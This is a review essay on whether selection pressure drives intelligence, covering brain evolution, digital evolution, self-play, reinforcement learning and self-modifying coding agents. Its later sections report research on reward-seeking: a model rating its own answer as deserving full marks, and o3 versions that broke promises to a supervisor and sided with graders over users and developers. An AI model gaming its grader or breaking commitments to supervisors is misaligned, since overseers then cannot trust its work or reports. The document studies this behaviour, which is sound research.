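If a brain's demands on the body limit its size, brains can keep growing over long periods only if the benefits of a larger brain keep rising, as they could in an arms race. In the 1970s the psychologist Harry Jerison argued from fossil skulls that predators and prey had driven each other's brains to grow. According to the summary in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, hoofed mammals in an arms race with carnivores evolved larger brains than those that were not. The same paper describes a later comparison by the ecologist Michio Kondoh of 623 pairs of predator and prey fish. Predators with relatively large brains tended to eat prey with relatively large brains, and the prey had relatively larger brains than the predators. An arms race would produce this pattern, but a predator might also need a larger brain to live where its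 prey lives.

Studies of living animals provide some evidence that predators select for intelligence in their prey. In *Predator-prey interactions as drivers of cognitive evolution*, Wooster, Whiting and colleagues cite studies in which striped mice with better cognition reacted faster to a predator's silhouette and survived longer in the wild, and pheasants with better spatial memory avoided predators more successfully. They hypothesize that predators and prey make each other more intelligent, but say that biologists have barely tested this.

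Field tests of how predators affect brain evolution have given contradictory results. When researchers moved guppies to streams with fewer predators, the fish evolved larger brains, though not equally in every stream, according to *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases in relative brain size*. Predators may select against large brains because a large brain needs more food, and a fish that spends more time looking for food meets more predators. But earlier comparisons of Trinidadian streams had found that guppies living with more predators had larger brains, smaller brains, or brains no different in size. Beston, Broyles and Walsh (2017), in *Increased juvenile predation is not associated with evolved differences in adult brain size*, studied killifish whose young are eaten by guppies and found no evolved difference in adult brain size. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca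 and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies*, call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that predators may affect brains differently at different ages.

Animals also have other ways to avoid being eaten. Tarlach (2017), in *Mammals*, reports on a study of 647 mammal species that had evolved several kinds of defence, each with its own trade-off. Wooster and colleagues note that prey species with armour or spines tend to have evolved smaller brains, and that a fast runner may gain more from muscle than from a bigger brain. A strong pressure to survive therefore favours intelligence only if it is the defence with the smallest trade-offs. In human ancestors, the causation might even have run the other way. Their brains grew as large predators declined in Africa, and one disputed explanation is that cleverer hominins helped to wipe the predators out.

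### Diet and group size in primates

An arms race can also take place within a species. According to the *social brain hypothesis*, primates evolved large brains to cope with one another. An animal in a group has to keep track of allies and rivals, cooperate with some and avoid being deceived by others, which becomes harder as its groupmates become cleverer. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar supported the idea in 1992 by showing that the neocortex, a region involved in learning and memory, makes up a larger share of the brain in primates that live in larger groups. He found no such relationship with the amount of fruit in their diet.

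In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) repeated the comparison with many more species and newer statistical methods. After they accounted for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system didn't. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien recalls that one earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous species and another in species where both sexes have several mates. Researchers had presented both results as support for the social brain hypothesis.

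DeCasien suggests two ways fruit could lead to larger brains. Fruit ripens at scattered places and times and often has a tough skin, so memory and flexibility help animals find and open it. Fruit also contains more usable energy than leaves, which makes it easier to meet the energy needs of a large brain. If the second explanation is right, brains could grow without thinking becoming more useful.

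A later analysis gave both sides some support. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) argue in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that the usual statistical method wrongly assumes that species adapt instantly to a new way of life. They estimated the delay from data for 128 species. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. More complex mating systems were generally associated with larger brains, but doubling the group size was associated with a slight decrease, of 2.7% over the 73 million years of the family tree. They also reinterpret the effect of diet. The difference between fruit eaters and leaf eaters may be due more to leaf eaters' brains shrinking than to fruit eaters' brains growing, perhaps because leaf eaters' large stomachs use energy that could have gone to the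 brain, the reverse of the trade-off seen in the guppies.

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life correlates with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) defends the social hypothesis, arguing that two studies that found no link between brain size and group size tested what limits brain size rather than what selects for larger brains.

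The social hypothesis has weaker support outside primates. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* notes that bears and the weasel family are mostly solitary but have relatively large brains, and finds no support for the hypothesis in overall brain size. *Why big brains?* likewise links carnivore brains to ecology, but finds that both ecology and social life matter in primates.

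None of these comparisons can show whether large groups or large brains came first. Large groups may favour large brains, or animals that evolved large brains for other reasons may be able to live in large groups. In Shultz and Dunbar's own causal analysis, neocortex size predicts group size.

### Models of how the human brain grew

Researchers can separate cause from effect within a model by changing one condition and seeing what evolves. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built such a model in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, in proportions set by her genes for each age. Her brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn skills that bring in more. She faces four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting food with a partner, competing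 against another individual, and competing alongside a partner against another pair.

González-Forero and Gardner tried every mixture of challenges to find the one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best match was about 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an animal can rely on its partner's skills instead of learning its own.

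Competition started arms races in the model, but they didn't lead to stable large brains. When everyone else has a large brain, food becomes so hard to win that an even larger brain no longer brings in enough extra food to fuel itself. The simulated females then did better by having offspring early, and brain size either cycled or collapsed. This counts against the idea that rivalry alone can drive intelligence upward without limit. But the simulated animals had a fixed energy budget, whereas an AI company that beats its rivals can raise more money and buy more computing power.

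The mixture of challenges is an estimate chosen to make the model fit, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) say in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that they know of few data that could check it. The model also treats social life only as a way of getting energy. It leaves out managing relationships, which is central to the social brain hypothesis.

González-Forero (2024) revised the explanation in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, using a model that follows evolution step by step, where the earlier version calculated only the endpoint. The new model also separates the traits selection acts on from those that change along with them. In the model, selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Brains evolve to be larger because the genetic changes that increase the number of follicles late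 in development also tend to enlarge the brain. A demanding environment and slowly diminishing returns to learning create this link.

McElreath (2018) wrote in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the 2018 model, that the brain must have grown because of how it helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. In the revised model the brain does bring in energy, but selection never favours it directly. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this follows from assuming, for simplicity, that the chance of survival is constant and that fertility depends only on follicles. The guppies in the artificial streams show that a larger brain can affect survival directly. The model also matches the species' final sizes better than the way they reached them. In its version of *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles.

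Despite these weaknesses, the revision shows that the selection account can be right even if its most natural prediction, that the rate of gain tracks the strength of the pressure for intelligence, is wrong. In the model, brains triple because the conditions in which individuals grow up and learn change, while the direct reward stays the same. The growth still counts as selection in the Price equation as long as brain size and fertility rise together.

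### Cumulative culture

The model produces human-sized brains only if young individuals keep benefiting from learning as they become more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, because someone surrounded by skilled people can keep learning from them after a lone learner would have run out of things to discover. According to *cultural brain hypotheses*, which build on this idea, large brains evolved for learning from others and for teaching, especially once there was a stock of knowledge to learn. More knowledge makes a larger brain more useful, and larger brains can hold more knowledge and add to it.

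*Cumulative culture* is the process by which people learn skills from others, improve them and pass them on, until the result is more than any one person could have invented. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, the complexity of stone tools suggests that it began in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago, when control of fire and woodworking also became established. The model places the change in learning at about the same time, after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. But it represents culture only through the returns to learning, so this agreement is suggestive at best.

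Culture later changed much faster than genes did. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles assume, as a rough estimate, that a new mutation takes 500 generations of 23 years, or 11,500 years, to spread through a population. In about that time, people went from the first crops to computers, while fossils suggest that their brains became slightly smaller. Yudkowsky emphasizes this because agriculture, science and computing each led to further advances, even though nobody could use them to enlarge a brain or speed up a neuron.

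Whether human culture supports the selection account or the self-improvement account depends on what the improving system is. If it is the individual brain, culture isn't self-improvement, since a modern baby has much the same brain as a baby born before farming. If it is a society, culture comes close to what the self-improvement account describes, because writing, mathematics and laboratories made people better at inventing things, including better ways to store and test ideas.

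However, selection was at work throughout. People copy successful hunters and abandon worse tools, and societies with better crops or weapons have displaced others. Every society has had hunger, rivals and trade, so we cannot tell from history whether culture would have kept growing without them. History does show that ability can grow much faster than genes change once people design the variants and keep the results. Cumulative culture therefore favours the self-improvement account of where the gains come from. It offers less support for a fast takeoff, because growth was very slow for most of human history.

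### How forecasters use the record

Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record to argue against the pessimistic view that AI progress will fizzle out because returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. On that view, each further gain of the same size takes, say, ten times as much work as the last. The steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took something like two million years. If brains had been that hard to improve, the second step should have taken ten times as long as the first.

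Natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains improved. If it still made comparable gains in comparable times, later improvements cannot have been much harder to find. An AI that gets better at design with each improvement should then speed up. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could put its gains into more hardware and better algorithms, which humans could not do because their brains are fixed, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than human civilization's.

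He calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified", though he thinks a more careful version leads to roughly the same conclusion. The comparison's main weakness is that elapsed time is a poor measure of how hard an improvement was to find. At 23 years per generation, a tripling of brain size in four million years is an average increase of about 0.0006% per generation. The guppy lines diverged by about 3% per generation, or roughly 1.5% per line if both changed equally. Breeders were using up existing variation and couldn't have kept this pace for long. But it was more than two thousand times the human rate, which suggests that the speed of human brain evolution depended mostly on how often a larger brain was a net advantage. Equal intervals could then mean only that the benefits of improvement were similar.

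Up to the human level, the fossils are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that each step in intelligence is much harder than the last. If each step had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, selection would probably not have produced *Homo sapiens* so soon. The fossils provide no evidence about whether the next step beyond humans is as easy as the earlier ones.

Others focus on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two species are close relatives, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but only humans do science or build machines. If such a small change made such a large difference, AI might also jump from nearly useless to overwhelmingly capable after a modest improvement.

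Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection never favoured skill at it. Humans are better by a much smaller margin at the things a chimpanzee's survival depends on. When selection began to favour the abilities behind technology and culture, simple changes that had not been needed before could bring large gains. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find such changes early. Christiano therefore expects AI to become more useful without a comparable jump.

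He also explains why selection came so late. It does not act on what distant descendants will need, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that makes the whole group powerful. The energy models are consistent with this in one respect, since in them brains grow when the challenges and the returns to learning change, not under a constant push toward human abilities.

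The reply is persuasive about the chimpanzee comparison, but it applies to AI only as far as developers can measure what is useful. If no test or customer rewards an ability, it could lag behind and then improve suddenly once someone begins to train for it. Christiano accepts that a single system can improve suddenly during training and argues only that the field as a whole doesn't. Language models also learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start, which is another reason not to expect the same jump if cumulative culture made most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The reply concerns how smooth progress will be and doesn't limit its speed, so AI's usefulness could rise without jumps and still accelerate into an intelligence explosion.

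### What one lineage can show

In a review of the fossil evidence, Martin confirms that average relative brain size increased in primates, carnivores and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) over tens of millions of years. But only the human line developed science and technology, and the causes of brain growth in other animals may not be the ones that mattered in humans. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe humans as "an effectively single data point".

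Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of brains, so producing it does not require a designer more intelligent than humans. This single case does not establish how likely the outcome was. Only a species that has become intelligent can ask how it happened, and it will find a history of successful steps behind it even if nearly every other lineage got stuck, so the steps may look easier than they were.

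A single evolutionary history cannot show what would have happened with weaker rivals, richer food or no culture. To find out, researchers would have to rerun evolution, changing one pressure at a time, which they can do only with fast-breeding or simulated organisms.

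## Experiments with digital evolution, self-play and reward

Computer programs suit experiments on selection because they can pass through thousands of generations in a few hours. In some experiments, programs compete only for memory and processor time, and nobody sets them a goal. In others, they have to beat an opponent or earn a reward that people have defined. Depending on the conditions, selection has produced results as different as superhuman Go players and ever shorter parasitic programs.

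### Digital organisms

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the earliest such worlds, Tierra, around 1990. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory "soup" in which self-copying machine code competed for processor time. Ray's starting program had 80 instructions and did nothing but copy itself. Copying errors created variants, and parasites soon appeared among them. A typical parasite had 45 instructions. It had lost its copying code and used a neighbour's instead.

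In Tierra, programs that could copy themselves without help also became shorter, in one case shrinking to 22 instructions, because a shorter program finishes copying itself sooner. Fitness was the number of copies, so a program gained little by computing anything else. Selection therefore removed code for the same reason that it shrinks the brain of an animal that already catches enough prey.

In a later system, Avida, programs could earn extra processor time by carrying out logic operations on numbers. The biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues used it in 2003 to study how a complex function evolves. The hardest operation on their list, "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit, and a program has to combine several simpler operations to perform it. Equals evolved in 23 of 50 populations when programs were also rewarded for the simpler operations, but in none of 50 when only equals was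 rewarded.

A large reward for a difficult ability was therefore not enough. Random mutation rarely produces a complex design in one step, so selection needs intermediate steps to reward. An engineer can work through stages that are useless on their own, which Kruel considers one advantage of intelligence over evolution. Avida's programs also succeeded partly because the researchers had drawn up a list of operations that led from easy to hard. That makes the experiment closer to selection by a breeder than Tierra was.

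### Evolution without a set goal

A more recent experiment had no list of tasks. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, placed up to 60,000 agents in a grid world of as many as a million cells. A small neural network without memory controls each agent. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they make offspring. An agent that has collected enough can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its network. Aaron Walsman, who led the study at Harvard's Kempner Institute, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

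One of the worlds is a beach, with food on dry land and water to one side. Agents that sensed only the resources in their own cell sometimes wandered inland, couldn't find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one run, this nearly doubled the uneaten biomass there within 50,000 steps. The population in the water had less and less biomass to live on, so it shrank until the last agent died around step 185,000.

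The researchers then gave the agents a compass. The population shrank at first, as before, but around step 150,000 some agents began to travel back and forth between water and land. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach of food, and the population remained largely stable until the run ended at two million steps.

Both populations faced a growing reward for going inland and coming back. In the population without a compass, the reward grew until the population went extinct. This contradicts the simplest prediction of the selection account, that the rate of gain rises with the strength of the pressure. These agents lacked information, and more pressure could not make up for that in the time they had.

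World size also affected whether inland foraging evolved. Agents with a compass evolved it in all four runs at every size from 256 × 256 cells upward, but less reliably in smaller worlds. Bejjani and colleagues then ran dozens more simulations at two sizes and found that agents in the larger world went extinct less often and discovered inland foraging sooner. Walsman told John that a large population is less likely to be wiped out early, so useful behaviour has more time to establish itself. A larger population also produces more mutations at once.

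Without being told to forage or hunt, agents that could see a patch of 7 × 7 cells spent less time moving and more time eating than blind agents did. They also attacked other agents less often, but about three quarters of their attacks killed.

These behaviours are still narrow. Agents with a compass learned to forage inland in every run on an island or an isthmus, but in only two of four runs around a lake and three of four beside a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that walking straight east or west always leads back to water on an island or isthmus, while the other terrains have no such rule. The agents evolved a rule that suited their terrain, and with small networks and no memory they could not have evolved much more. Walsman doesn't know what it would take to evolve something as clever as an octopus.

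### Self-play

Once agents can feed themselves reliably, a grid world offers little reward for further intelligence. An opponent that keeps improving can supply one. In *self-play*, a program trains against itself or its own earlier versions, so its opponent becomes stronger whenever it does. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts, defeated the earlier AlphaGo versions that had beaten the world's best players. Its training repeated five steps:

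1. A neural network takes a board position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the network to choose which continuations to examine. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
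5. The new network takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far.

The improvement comes mostly from steps 2 to 4. The search turns the current network into a slightly stronger player, the network learns to imitate that player, and the next search starts from a better network. In the Price equation, these steps make the transmission term positive. Only step 5 selects among versions. DeepMind left that step out of the later program AlphaZero, which still became superhuman, so selecting among versions was not essential. AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to determine who had won.

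OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment put teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before hiding. The seekers found a flaw in the simulated physics that let them ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

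Each side's solution created a new problem for the other, so the researchers didn't have to write a list of tasks, as Avida's researchers had. But locking the boxes was the last new strategy OpenAI reported. An arms race can stall when one side has no way left to counter the other, and in a small world with a few objects that happens soon. OpenAI also gave the agents new tasks that involved memory or moving objects, to test whether they had learned anything more general. They learned some of these tasks faster than agents with other training, but the advantage was small.

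### Evolving programs that fight each other

*Digital Red Queen* tests more directly whether an arms race produces general ability. It uses Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the computer runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can scatter instructions that stop any process running them, copy itself to many places, or search for its opponent before striking. It can also overwrite its own code or its opponent's, because the memory doesn't separate programs from data.

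Kumar and colleagues score a battle by how long each warrior survives and how many others it outlives. In a two-warrior battle, two points are spread evenly over the battle's length, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's share equally. If both survive to the end, each gets one point. If one eliminates the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5.

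The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. The algorithm sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, then keeps the best of each kind rather than only the highest scorers overall. This preserves weak but unusual warriors that may later lead to strong ones. Removing this sorting made the results worse, especially in later rounds.

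They first evolved warriors against one fixed opponent at a time, using 294 human-written warriors as opponents. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model beat only 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each opponent, at least one evolved warrior could beat or tie with 96.3% of them, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Each had mostly learned to exploit the opponent it trained against.

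In the full version, every round produces a champion, and the next warrior has to do well against all previous champions. The team ran this 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. The share that the champions beat or tied with rose over the rounds, even in runs where each warrior faced only the previous champion. One of the strongest warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones outright, although the language model had been trained on little code of this kind and each run included only one human-written opponent.

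At the same time, champions from separate runs came to perform more alike against the same opponents, though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence is weak and shows up only when they combine many runs. Within each run, behaviour also changed less from round to round, partly because the experiment's design makes each new champion a smaller share of the opponents that the next one faces.

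In preliminary tests, larger language models didn't produce significantly better warriors. If that result holds, the number of attempts and the quality of the testing mattered more in this experiment than the model's general ability. But Core War's language is unusual enough that a larger model may have known little more about it than a smaller one. The language model also didn't improve as the warriors did, so it wrote the last warrior with the same ability as the first.

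### Why an arms race can go in circles

The experiment is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for the idea that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their position relative to others. A competitor in an arms race can therefore beat each new rival without improving overall.

In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, suppose each new player only has to beat the previous one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors, so three wins in a row lead back to the starting strategy. If a new player has to do well against all three earlier players, none of the old strategies is good enough, and selection favours a new strategy if the game has one.

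Core War contains many such circles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of earlier champions each warrior had to face from one to ten, the number of circles fell by 77%. The experimenters chose to keep old champions as opponents, whereas in nature a species no longer faces a rival that has died out. In González-Forero and Gardner's model of human brain evolution, competition could also make brain size cycle or collapse, but because of the energy that large brains need.

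Observers can tell whether competitors are improving or going in circles only by using a test that doesn't change along with them. In Core War, the 317 human-written warriors were that test. Biologists have no such test for predators and prey over millions of years, which is one reason the evidence on arms races in animals is so inconclusive.

### Self-play with language models

Researchers have used language models to write the players for several other games. According to Kumar and colleagues, Dharna and colleagues had models write strategies for a chase between two players and for attacks on another language model's safeguards. Bachrach and colleagues used a related method for checkers. In these cases, selection improves the players but doesn't change the models that write them.

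*SPIRAL* (2025) trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning on multi-turn, zero-sum games. Practice at simple games, such as a three-card version of poker, also improved the models' reasoning on mathematics problems. This gain is broader than AlphaGo Zero's, which was confined to Go. But the models had already learned from a great deal of human writing, so the games may have strengthened reasoning habits they had picked up there, such as working through cases one by one.

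These games have rules that determine the winner. Without such rules, a language model's reward has to come from another source, which can be the model itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested this by training a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, mostly on questions about itself. The model gave each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria for the score, and training then made highly rated answers more likely.

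Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting point, with the same questions in the same order, and every run led to different behavior. Some models produced claims of human feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to say that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and nearly all the questions lacked a right answer. Still, the runs involved plenty of selection, and nothing directed it toward ability. The result also resembles Menezes's prediction about systems that control their own score, though this model did not plan to change its goal.

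### Reinforcement learning as selection on behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned more reward. The mathematics can be the same as in evolution, although nothing reproduces and the things that spread are ways of behaving. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some versions of the method follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of competing types change. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition of a *cognitive pattern* as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, and such patterns gain or lose influence through selection.

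*Physics of RL* gives a simple model of how this works. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which a pattern is active, *S* the average reward of those attempts, and *L* the average reward of all others. The overall average is

*R* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

and the pressure on the pattern is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *L*)

This expression is the covariance between reward and the presence of the pattern, which the selection term of the Price equation measures. Suppose attempts with the pattern get an average reward of 0.8 and attempts without it get 0.3. If the pattern appears in 1% of attempts, the pressure is about 0.005. If it appears in half of them, the pressure is 0.125, or 25 times as much. Selection therefore can't spread a pattern that never appears, and it spreads a useful but rare one slowly at first.

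The same logic can eliminate correct strategies. A strategy spreads only if it earns more reward than average, so one that solves a problem 40% of the time becomes rarer if another solves it 70% of the time. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), training can replace a model's correct but hard, field-specific strategies with easier ones. The model then does better on average but may do worse on problems that only the lost strategies could solve. This loss isn't inevitable. After long training on varied tasks, a small Nvidia model always solved some kinds of problem that its starting version never solved, however many attempts it had.

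*Physics of RL* applies its model to *reward-seeking*, in which an AI works out what will earn reward and acts on it. Reward-seeking is rare early in training, so most attempts give the AI practice in task-specific skills. If those skills improve quickly, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it can spread. But reward-seeking can help with every task, while skills for one task may not help with others. In the model, a greater variety of tasks favours reward-seeking, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over.

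Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, turns this kind of reasoning into a framework for measuring what makes a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on real language models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, will spread strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore make an AI both more generally capable and more focused on what its graders reward.

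Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does what it expects to earn reward behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as both goals lead to the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the *grader*, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

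Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. For a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, while the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke its promise 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

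Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, training made little difference. This suggests that the model became more responsive to graders in particular, not just to anything it had read in the documents.

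*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the finding. Reward-seeking may require longer or more varied training than Olmo received, as the models of selection would predict, but one failed replication cannot confirm that. For now, the finding is good evidence about o3 but weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

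### When pressure led to general ability

Stronger selection pressure alone explains few of the differences between these experiments. Abilities became more general when the tests became more varied, as when warriors faced a succession of champions, but they rarely extended far beyond what the tests covered. Selection also required that useful variants be likely enough to arise. Avida rewarded intermediate steps, the foragers had a compass, and the language models began with human knowledge.

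A reliable external way to judge success was just as important. The rules of Go and Core War determine the winner beyond dispute, while a grader's score can reward a model for predicting what the grader will favor. This makes it harder to select for ability in open-ended work such as AI research, where no rule determines which of two ideas is better.

People supplied most of these conditions, so the experiments are better evidence about breeder selection than about what an unattended environment would produce. They also leave the self-improvement account largely untested. AlphaGo Zero's better networks helped train even better ones, but they didn't change the training method DeepMind's engineers had written. None of the other systems improved the process that produced its successors either. The kind of gains Good described could appear only in systems that edit their own code or training.

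## Experiments with AI systems that improve themselves

A system that edits its own code can become much better at a task without becoming any better at editing its code. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a roadmap for research on RSI, keeps these two kinds of progress apart by defining an *improver*, the part of a system that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. In round *k*, the improver *I*ₖ takes the current version of something, *X*ₖ, together with feedback Φₖ on how well it works, and produces the next version:

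*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ)

The thing being improved, *X*, can be a single answer, a model, or a *harness*, the code around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. As long as the improver, *I*, stays the same, further rounds are ordinary optimization. The process becomes recursive when the changes alter *I* and later rounds use the revised version.

Gains can compound only if the improver itself gets better at making improvements. Suppose an improver adds 5 points to a test score in each round, so that ten rounds add 50. If each round also makes the improver 10% more productive, ten rounds add about 80 points, and the tenth alone adds nearly 12. After three rounds, however, the totals are 15 and 16.6, a difference that ordinary noise in test scores could easily hide.

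The roadmap therefore recommends testing the improver directly by giving the original and revised versions the same starting system and budget, then comparing the gains each produces. Most experiments on self-improving AI report only the rise in task score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes one of the best-known self-improving AI systems. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple harness with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent can rewrite the harness but not the model. Zhang and colleagues chose programming as the task because changing a harness is programming, so an agent that gets better at the task should also get better at changing itself.

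One round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the top agents go on to a further 140.
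5. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

In step 1, the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working successors it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no successors gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no successors gets about 0.05. Strong agents are therefore the likeliest parents, but the search moves on from those it has used often and never rules out a weak one.

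Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two public benchmarks. SWE-bench problems come from real software projects and often require changes to several files. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot. Among other changes, the agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

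The Polyglot result is somewhat inflated because it comes from the 50 tasks that the search used to find its best agent. That agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both sets, so almost a third of the apparent gain probably came from selecting agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

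| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent becomes a parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, so the improver never got better, the system still made about 60% of the full gain. The other 40% depended on improved agents making the changes, which is the experiment's best evidence for recursive improvement. The failure rates give some further support, since 51% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in a single run probably doesn't explain a ten-point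 gap.

Removing the archive hurt performance more than removing self-modification did. Each change then had to build on the latest agent, so one bad change would hold back everything after it, and the score on Polyglot didn't rise at all. With the archive, the system could return to earlier agents and branch off from them, and it could continue through a temporary decline. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, which fits Harris's point that a worse successor can be a step toward a much better one. The losses from removing self-modification and from removing the archive add up to more than the whole gain, so the two parts must work together, and the gain can't be divided exactly between them.

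The researchers chose the benchmarks. The models and the rules for picking parents and keeping agents stayed the same throughout, and the agents could not edit those rules. There is no sign that later rounds went faster. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced roughly six new agents a day. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the starting harness solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the harness that evolved on Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini did the test tasks, added only about one percentage point when it ran on either of two Claude models. Some of the changes may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

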